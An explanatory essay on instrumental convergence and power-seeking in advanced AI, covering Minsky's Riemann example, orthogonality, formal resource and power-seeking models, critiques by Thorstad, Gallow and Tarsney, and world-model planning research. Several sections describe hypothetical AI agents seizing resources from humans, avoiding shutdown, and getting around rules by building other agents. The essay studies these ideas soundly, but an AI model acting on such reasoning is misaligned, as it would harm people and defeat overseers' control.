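# What advanced AI might do with its resources, and whether its purposes can be inferred from outside

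## What might an advanced AI do with its resources?

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked what a machine much more capable than people would do with the matter, energy and computers under its control. In one of the older examples, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof faster. The machine aims to compute, and it seizes matter because it needs matter to build computers.

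These accounts of the story are second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* as an idea that "possibly originates" with Minsky. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) gives a first-hand account of a similar idea. Drexler recalls a conversation in about 1990 with Minsky, who then chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal.

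In the same conversation, Minsky gave a more everyday example, that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. The drink is the final goal in this example, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake, while language is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. For adults, the usual example is money, which people want for what it buys, as Dung notes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*

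The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, and Minsky's example depends on this difference. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a person who asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wants it as part of some larger purpose. That purpose requires someone to be alive to read the proof, and nobody wants the proof enough to kill everyone on Earth for it. If the programmers make proving the hypothesis the machine's only final goal, they leave out both the larger purpose and the limits on what people would do to get the proof.

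The machine might keep using resources even after it finds a proof. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected value than the one before, but the agent has reason to continue as long as no other action has higher expected value. The argument depends on this condition, because the agent would stop if checking had some drawback or if it had something better to do.

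Computing means taking a physical system through a series of rule-governed steps so that its final state gives an answer. A person adding up a bill on paper is computing, and so is a server checking a proof line by line. A simulation is a computation whose steps track the states of another system, real or imagined. A weather model tracks the atmosphere hour by hour, and a computer game can track a city that never existed. Minsky's machine could search for its proof without simulating anything. Physical expansion means taking control of more matter, energy or space, as when a firm buys the next field for a second data centre or a probe mines an asteroid to build copies of itself.

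The purpose of an action or object is the goal it serves for the agent behind it. Someone who puts a kettle on may want tea or a hot-water bottle, and the kettle looks the same either way. A trace is anything an agent leaves that an outsider can observe, such as steam from the kettle, an electricity bill, a radio signal, or a log of commands.

### Does intelligence settle the goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human ones, could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi for ever. If the thesis is right, we cannot work out an AI's final goals, and what they require, from its intelligence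 alone.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also connect to how an agent makes decisions, which may also take processing power. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

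Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he doesn't require the ends to be sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and his thesis requires only that. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

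According to Dung, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that even humans can step back from their goals and ask whether those goals are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. It probably should, but their objection works only if the superintelligence would also be motivated to give up a goal it judged indefensible. The ability to make that judgment does not by itself provide the motive.

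A newer objection is based on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that orthogonality does not apply to them. Training selects answers likely to satisfy users, and since those answers must usually be both correct and good, a model learns knowledge and values together. On this account, a model would also choose intermediate steps because they seem plausible to it, not merely because they could in principle lead to its final goal, and this would keep it from turning the world into paperclips. The argument may well be right about what one way of training tends to produce, but it does not refute Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible. It also relies on how models answer prompts, which is different from how an agent would act with a planet's resources.

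### Expand, stay compact, wait, or mix

Knowing that an agent is very intelligent is not enough to predict what it will do with its resources. Writers on the subject have still given general answers, mostly by reasoning about what would be useful to many different agents.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals would send self-copying probes in all directions until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach. The futurist John Smart holds that advanced civilisations turn inward and pack their computing into ever smaller and denser matter. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that a civilisation whose main aim is computing might gather resources early and then lie dormant until the universe is colder, when each unit of energy allows more computation. An advanced AI might also keep most of its computing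 at home and send a little elsewhere. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, but it rests on his premise that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere, and would need just one successful probe to get them.

Smart and the proponents of waiting were writing about civilisations in general, including extraterrestrial ones, but their reasons come from physics and would apply equally to a machine. The mixed answer is less stable than it looks, because probes that copy themselves would multiply after launch. An agent that meant to send out only a little would also have to make its probes stop copying themselves.

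### Why an agent that only computes could still be dangerous

Bostrom rejects the compact answer, which sounds the safest for people, that a superintelligence would be content with enough hardware to run its own mind "along with some virtual reality". More hardware would let the machine think faster and for longer, and it could use further matter for backups and defences. He applies the point to the machine that calculates pi. That machine would have a reason to destroy the human species if it expected to reach more decimals that way than by cooperating, because people might get in its way and their bodies are also matter it could use.

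*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the danger to indifference rather than hostility. Yudkowsky noted in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a machine would prefer to convert the last of the solar system into computers even for a tiny gain toward its goal, if nothing in its goals gave weight to what was there before.

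The physicist Frank Tipler has asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Others expect such agents to behave well because they benefit from trade and cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model partly to test such claims. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent assigns a value to each region's possible final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of those states equally. An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live still has a reason to act there if it can collect resources there and use them in regions it does care about. It will trade with people as long as it gains more by trading than by seizing their resources.

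Tipler's point about abundance is much weaker in this setting. Abundant resources elsewhere do not protect a region that is easy to strip, and the Earth would presumably be the easiest for a machine built on it. But the model is limited because it assumes cleanly separate regions and an agent that always finds the best available plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves call the separation not entirely realistic.

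Writers disagree about how likely any of this is. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky thought that only extreme recklessness would lead anyone to make the Riemann hypothesis a machine's sole final goal. He also thought that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, provided its designers had given it friendly goals. The supplement to his later book is much more pessimistic, because it holds that current methods produce final goals that researchers can neither predict nor shape well. Among philosophers, some of the debate concerns instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish it in a form strong enough to support the fear of catastrophe.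 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is such an instrumental goal, but doubts that one can predict much from it.

### How could an outsider tell?

AIs with different goals might leave the same traces. If an AI whose goals nobody knows ran a large data centre in a desert, its processors might be searching for a proof, forecasting next month's grain prices, or simulating a world's history. An observer at the fence could measure the power supply and the temperature of the cooling water and still not know which of these the AI was doing.

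Inspecting an AI's computations would help an observer infer its purposes, but even an observer who correctly identifies what it is computing may have found only an instrumental goal. Suppose the logs show that the AI is forecasting grain prices. It might want the forecast in order to trade, the profits in order to buy more processors, and the processors in order to find a proof. Similarly, an AI that simulates a world might value the simulation in itself, or it could be testing a plan that it intends to carry out in the real world.

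Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers were competent, one can ask what goal they wanted it to pursue. If engineers copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Without knowing either, one can still work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal and expect the agent to pursue those. An outsider studying an unfamiliar machine has no designer to question and no human original to compare it with, so only the third method is available. That method supports a forecast that the machine will gather energy and computers, whatever its final goal. But it is of little use for inferring the goal from the computers, because machines with the goal of proving theorems, forecasting prices or simulating worlds would all have reason to build a data centre.

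## Why would agents with different goals all want computing power?

The expectation that machines with very different goals would all build data centres goes back largely to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but avoided the word. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want, and nobody would call that a drive. On Bostrom's account, an AI could seek computers for the same sort of reason.

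### From a goal to a bigger computer

The argument starts from a definition of intelligence. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript of a talk on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition does not specify the goal or how engineers built the system.

Omohundro adds that such a system has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and an opponent can win money from them with a series of bets. He expects a self-improving machine to look for such weaknesses and remove them when doing so takes few resources. In the limit, it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility, which means scoring each outcome of an action, weighting the score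 by the outcome's probability, and picking the action with the highest total.

The next premise is that better thinking helps with almost any goal. A machine that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, does better at everything it attempts afterwards, so even an improvement that takes many resources can be worthwhile. The last premise is that more physical resources also help. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and Omohundro writes that "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". This sentence is the central example in an article, also called *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website Arbital.

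Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue anything that would help achieve many different final goals in many different situations. He calls this instrumental convergence.

In this argument, agents want computing power because it helps them think better and make use of matter and energy. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on Omohundro's own website, gives the example of a chess robot, which needs computers to run its algorithms and would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors. A faster computer lets the robot examine more moves. Other agents, such as the machine that calculates pi, have goals that consist mostly of computing, and they would turn matter and energy into processors. Better planning also helps an agent collect energy more efficiently, and that energy can run more processors. Bostrom's agent that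 cares only about its home planet could use resources from other star systems to build computers that work out how to use the home planet better.

An agent can want computing power without engineers building in that desire. But the Arbital article points out that a program will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. A system could also come to seek more computing power without this understanding, if its programmers kept adding hardware, its results improved, and training reinforced whatever behaviour had come before the improvement.

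### When better thinking is not worth its price

Bostrom limits the premise about thinking by arguing that an agent has no general reason to want every kind of intelligence or knowledge, because which abilities are useful depends on its goals and circumstances. An agent that can rely on good expert advice may have little use for expertise of its own. Thinking also takes time, effort and storage. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

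He also partly disagrees with Omohundro about consistency. An agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of sorting them out. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Omohundro also expected a machine to remove its irrationalities only if doing so did not take too many resources.

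Bostrom considers better thinking enormously valuable for an agent whose goals have no natural stopping point and which could become the first superintelligence, because it might gain enough of an advantage to shape the whole future to its liking. Most agents are not in that position. Bostrom applies similar limits to matter and energy. An agent that lacks the technology to gather them efficiently may be better off leaving them alone, and an agent that starts late may find that its competitors already hold everything within reach.

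### A region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the part of the argument about matter and energy. Their model has separate regions, and at each step the agent divides a pool of resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has allocated there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up resources or yield new ones. The agent tries to maximize the total value of the regions' final states.

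Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to start but causes no permanent loss of resources and yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return more than they took. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, and let u be the highest total value it can reach in the other regions without taking resources from that one. If a cheap lunch there would supply enough resources to reach a total above u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the agent instead cares a little about the region, let d be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources there if doing so lets it reach a total above u + d elsewhere.

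A toy world from the same paper makes this easy to calculate. Regions consist of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose its home region holds the bits 1, 0, 0 and a second region, where people live, holds 1, 1. The agent gives no weight to the second region and starts with no energy.

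If the agent leaves the people alone, it can burn one of its own 0s and use the energy to flip the other, which gives it two 1s, so u = 2. If it burns both bits in the people's region, it can flip both of its own 0s and finish with three 1s, so u = 3. It therefore burns the people's bits, because that gives the higher u.

Now suppose the agent values each 1 in the people's region w times as much as a 1 in its own. Leaving the people's region alone is worth 2 + 2w in total, and burning it is worth 3. The agent spares the region only if w is more than one half, so an agent with only mild goodwill toward the people would still burn it.

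The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It guarantees only that the agent will take some resources from the neglected region, possibly only a few. In the toy world, the agent burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as the other regions contain enough 0s to flip. To argue that the real Earth would be worth stripping, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter.

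The model also leaves out the half of Omohundro's argument that concerns thinking. An agent that always finds the best strategy might still want processors as material for its goal, but it doesn't need them to plan better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and leave agents with limited reasoning to future work, where they expect an incentive to acquire computing power might appear. They suggest that the present model could crudely represent this incentive by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources, and more often after that.

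### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad explains in detail before criticising. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The model's world has a finite number of states. The agent moves between them, receives a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

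Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) so that power measures only what the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly the ability to do well whatever one's goals turn out to be.

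"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" determines what "most" reward functions favour by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how often each option is optimal. For example, a machine that cares only about where it ends up might be able to shut down, or to stay on and settle in either of two rooms. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms does in the other four, so staying on is optimal in four of the six.

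Their theorems generalise the count. By one theorem, if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, after some relabelling of states, then the first state has at least as much power on most reward functions, for every γ. By a matching theorem about actions, when two actions lead to separate parts of the world, the one that keeps more options open tends to be optimal.

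Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. Their proofs cover only optimal policies, which are the best possible for a given reward function. A trained system follows whatever policy its training produced, which may not be optimal, and its developers did not choose its rewards at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the work to trained agents in 2023, though Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to such extensions too.

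One of those objections is that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over the world. An agent might want to stay in a good position to save whales, and the theorems don't imply that it would need to disempower anyone.

Another objection is that the same counting can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a group of many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. With ten of these states and the same two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten of every twelve assignments. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents would now enter Dreamland. One reply is that an intelligent agent would see the ten states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply,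 but accepting it means giving up the counting on which the original conclusion depended.

Dreamland is a bigger problem for the theorems than for Omohundro's argument, which does not rely on counting states. The Arbital article instead takes particular goals (making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and building a happy civilisation across many galaxies) and explains what more energy would do for each. Having more ways to count sheep would not help an agent make paperclips the way more energy can.

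Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so it does not matter how many other values one could get by shuffling them. He would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one. An AI that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training might be just as unlikely to end up with a shuffled version of them.

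His evidence that AI systems do learn this well is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not that an agent would act on it when it could take extra processors. Finding out whether trained agents take computing power that nobody gave them requires testing them and checking their logs.

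### From an incentive to a prediction

Even if computing power would help almost every agent, it doesn't follow that almost every agent would pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it, and he finds both in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

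In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attacks the same step. He asks what can be predicted about an agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds biases towards certain choices but no guarantees. As Thorstad reports, one of these biases is towards keeping options open. Gallow doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower people, since a world with fewer agents may offer fewer options. He also warns that the thesis becomes trivially true if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, because everyone has a use for that.

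*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. It replies that its argument does not depend on picking goals at random, because it derives the direction of the AI's incentive from premises about the AI's persistence. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength is not enough to predict what the AI will do.

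Tarsney gives the most careful defence of this idea, though only a partial one. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has unknown goals, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers. He compares the ranges of prospects that different choices leave open to it, where a prospect assigns a probability to each outcome. If one choice keeps every prospect that another offers and adds more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. This is because the wider range contains a slightly better version of the agent's favourite prospect from the narrower one, with a little probability moved from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

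Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as examples of resources that might widen the range in every direction. He admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation. Still, the result is not just true by definition, because such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the wider range.

Real choices usually close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, which counts against the position he defends. His proof compares two kinds of control, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of one half and leaves the rest at one sixth each.

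Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the probability of one to one half. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, should rule out the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of five sixths. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, should raise the probability of the good one, for an expected utility of one half instead of one third. We can't predict which option an agent will prefer without knowing which kind it is. An AI with enough money for either a secure backup or a faster computer might face this kind of choice, and we couldn't predict which it would buy even if agents with different goals tend to want similar resources.

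Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That chance would tempt most agents unless taking it meant giving up a great deal or they could already expect to do well without it. In a crowded world where no agent can hope for that much control, and where seeking power is risky, he expects the thesis to predict relatively little. So the argument that agents would want computing power whatever their goals is strongest for an agent without serious rivals, which is the situation Bostrom mainly had in mind.

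### Goals that can be met

How much computing an agent wants also depends on what kind of goal it has. According to the Arbital article, an agent will use every joule it can get if, for each plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. Open-ended goals such as making as many diamonds as possible easily meet this condition. *Instrumental Convergence*, the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that a superintelligence would rather not share the universe, but it similarly ties the benefit of having more resources to preferences that nothing could fully satisfy.

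A goal that sounds modest can still meet the Arbital condition. An agent that wants one button to stay pressed might be 99.9 per cent sure of success, and could use the energy of another star to become 99.99 per cent sure. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, it stops only when continuing has a downside, though a small one can be enough. If another check would raise its confidence by 0.00009, and the agent counts the electricity used as a loss of 0.001, it stops. According to the Arbital article, an agent should therefore show restraint if it is penalised for its impact and can also satisfy its goal in a limited region with limited effort. The article adds that engineers would have to build such an agent on purpose.

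Engineers could instead build an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of success, an idea the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure this would be safe, because one reliable way to pass a threshold is to build a second machine that maximises success, and nothing in the first agent's goal would rule that out.

### Impatience

An agent that cares much less about the future than the present has less reason to invest in anything, including computers. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology. Yet he also argues that an agent which discounts the future at a constant rate might never reach a point where expansion stops being worthwhile. The benefit of a probe launched in a hundred million years is tiny when discounted to today, but so is the value of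 the resources needed to launch it.

The two points are compatible because an agent's decision depends on how long it must wait between paying and gaining, not on when it pays. Suppose a data centre costs 1 unit now and returns 2 units in ten years. An agent that discounts by 5 per cent a year values the return at about 1.2 and builds. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent values it at only about 0.7 and does not build, now or in any later year when the terms are the same. If the data centre paid back within one year, the more impatient agent would build it too. Impatience therefore rules out slow projects but not quick ones, such as seizing computers that already exist.

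### Another hour of planning

Bostrom's footnote on the value of information gives a rule for when to stop thinking. The value of a piece of information is how much better the agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it, assuming it makes the best decision available in each case. In the idealised case this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change its decision. But planning takes time that the agent could use for something else, so it should stop when it expects to gain more from using the time that way.

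In this example, a machine earns 100 points if it delivers a medicine. Its present plan has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Each round of planning halves that chance, but each hour of delay subtracts 3 points because patients are waiting. The machine can leave now or plan for another hour. The table compares a computer that completes one round of planning an hour with one that completes two.

| Rounds of planning | Chance of failure | Expected points, one hour per round | Expected points, half an hour per round |
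|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 10% | 87 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 89 | 92 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 88.5 | 93 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 86.75 | 92.75 |

On the slower computer, the machine should plan for two hours and then leave, because a third hour would gain 2.5 points and lose 3. On the faster one, it should plan for three rounds, which take an hour and a half. It ends up 4 points better off, so the faster computer is worth at most 4 points to it for this delivery. An infinitely fast computer could add no more than 11, because the total can't exceed 100.

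Diminishing returns therefore limit the value of planning for a single task, but they limit an agent with many tasks much less. If the machine expects a thousand such deliveries, the faster computer is worth 4,000 points, which illustrates Omohundro's argument about improvements that last. An agent whose goal is itself to compute has no such limit. If its goal is to calculate digits of pi, each new digit counts as much as the one before, even after the machine has run out of useful things to plan.

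### Goals about how to act

The arguments so far concern agents that care about results, but an agent might also care about what it does. For example, it might refuse to take computers without permission even when taking them would bring about everything else it wants. Tarsney thinks that if agents can have such preferences, no instrumental goal is certain to attract all of them, since any agent might dislike the required action enough to reject it. But someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. Tarsney therefore thinks the two possibilities might cancel out, leaving agents still more likely than not to choose power.

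That reply works only if the observer knows nothing about the system. Developers who train a system to ask before it uses more hardware have tried to make an aversion to acquiring computing power more likely than a taste for it. If they succeed, Tarsney's symmetry no longer describes their system.

Omohundro doubted that rules of this kind would hold. He considered giving a machine a revulsion against changing its own code, and expected it to look for a way around the revulsion, perhaps by building other agents to run the modified code. His objection is strong against a narrow rule added to a goal that otherwise rewards getting around it. It is weaker against an agent that cares about the result as well as the act, and would object just as much to another machine taking the computers on its behalf.

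## What would an AI run simulations for?

An AI might run a simulation as a means or as an end. The simulation is a means if the AI would drop it after learning the result some other way, and an end if the AI would run it anyway. For example, a shipping company that simulates a storm to decide whether to delay a voyage would skip the simulation if someone could tell it what the storm will do. Someone who builds a model railway wants to see the trains run, and would run them even knowing exactly where they would go.

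An AI that uses simulation for some other purpose, such as planning a medicine delivery, has a reason to stop once it has served that purpose, while an AI that values the simulation itself may have no such reason.

### Trying out actions before taking them

An agent can plan by testing actions in its world model, its internal representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It feeds in a possible action and gets back a predicted next state, then feeds in that state with another action, and repeats this for as many steps as it wants to look ahead. After trying several sequences of actions, it starts on the one with the best predicted outcome. The model doesn't need to copy every detail of reality to be useful, as Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

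An agent can also practise inside its world model, where its mistakes do no damage. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft this way. Their world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first imitated the human players, then improved by trial and error inside the model, without playing the real game until its final test.

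In that test, the agent started with nothing and had an hour to find a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts, but no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent of attempts. The world model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the simulated inventory sometimes changed over time.

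*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead such models can guide a robot arm. Its main tests used simulated tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. When the models predicted five steps ahead, they reliably ranked the expert's moves above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, and a predictor 81 times larger did no better.

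The planner also struggled when Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. Its success rate fell from 92 to 41 per cent when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The planner scored each sequence by how close it came to the target, but good and bad starts often look alike after five steps, and an arm may even have to move away from the target first to get a better grip. With the learned model, imagining thirty steps instead of five raised success on whole tasks from 30 to 47 per cent for the same computation. Nearby subgoals taken from an expert raised it to 76 per cent. In these tests, looking further ahead or knowing what to aim for next helped the agent more than a larger model did.

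Looking further ahead also makes predictions less accurate, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction and errors build up. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, the gap between a plan's reward in the model and its reward in reality can grow linearly with the number of imagined steps. Planning makes this worse because it favors errors that make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that a ball can pass through a thin wall. Most routes never touch the wall, but a planner searching for the shortest route will choose the one that goes through it. Researchers call this "hallucinating value" (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026).

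A crude model is often good enough for planning. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that a rough model that responds to actions is more useful than a visually rich one that barely does, because a planner has to compare the results of different actions. The software agents in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) use such simple predictions. Before an agent calls an outside tool, for example to get a list of networks, a world model predicts what the tool would return without needing a copy of the networks, and the agent uses the prediction to revise its plan.

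An agent may have a world model even if nobody built one into it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy. But the policy could contain all the information needed to simulate the environment even if the agent never runs a simulation.

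### Testing designs

Engineers simulate bridges because building and breaking real ones is slow and expensive. An AI would have the same reason to simulate a new processor or a space probe. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent that extends its own simulator. It starts with an ordinary physics engine, which can predict motion and contact but not how glue sets or how a fan pushes a ball. The agent experiments with unfamiliar objects, writes code for the effects the engine lacks, estimates quantities such as how long the glue takes to set, and tests plans in the extended simulator before acting.

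The agent solved all 25 of its runs in five simulated settings, while three other designs using the same language model each solved between 14 and 16. Its median run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for an agent that acted without a supplied simulator.

Careful simulation mattered most when the agent couldn't undo its mistakes. In one task, it had to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settled at a given height, and an overshoot could burst a balloon on the ceiling. The full agent succeeded in all five runs. A version that didn't account for its uncertainty succeeded in three, and a version without the standard method for estimating physical quantities succeeded in two. In tasks where mistakes mattered less, such as filling and heating jugs of water, both of these versions succeeded in every run, sometimes in fewer steps than the full agent.

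The simulator did not have to be accurate everywhere. In a bridge-building task, the agent's model wrongly predicted the position of the lifted beam, but the agent still used the model to check where to place individual blocks. The agent then measured the tilt of the assembled beam to decide how high to release it. But a simulator can't predict how glue behaves if it doesn't model glue, so the agent had to experiment first. A more advanced AI might work out some of the glue's behavior from its chemistry, but it would still need to find out what the glue was made of.

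### Predicting people and other agents

An AI that deals with people or rival machines would benefit from predicting what they will do. A trading AI, for example, might need to predict the lowest price a competitor will accept. It can usually estimate this well enough from the competitor's costs and past prices, just as an insurer can predict the number of claims from a million drivers without modelling anyone's thoughts. A detailed model of a mind is worth the computation only when a single decision matters a lot and depends on that particular mind, such as whether a certain general will surrender.

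Two agents of similar ability can't both predict each other by full simulation. Each simulation would have to contain the other agent's simulation, which would contain the first again, so neither would finish. They would have to stop at some depth or reason about each other's incentives instead.

Modelling another planner may also endanger the agent doing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how an agent searching for good plans may create subsystems with goals of their own, which can harm the agent if they become powerful and their goals differ from its own. An accurate model of a cunning rival could become such a subsystem.

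An AI might also want to know about advanced agents it has never met, such as machines built by civilisations around other stars. It could simulate many simplified histories in which life evolves and builds machines, and count how often the machines end up with each goal. The results might help it decide how much of its resources to devote to defence, or whether to expect trading partners. But they would depend heavily on its assumptions about evolution and engineering, and its own origin might be the only real case it could check those assumptions against. If it only wants to know whether such agents would gather energy, it could infer from instrumental convergence that they probably would, without running any simulation.

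### Processes with no shortcut

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in three operations. Other processes may have no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run all its steps.

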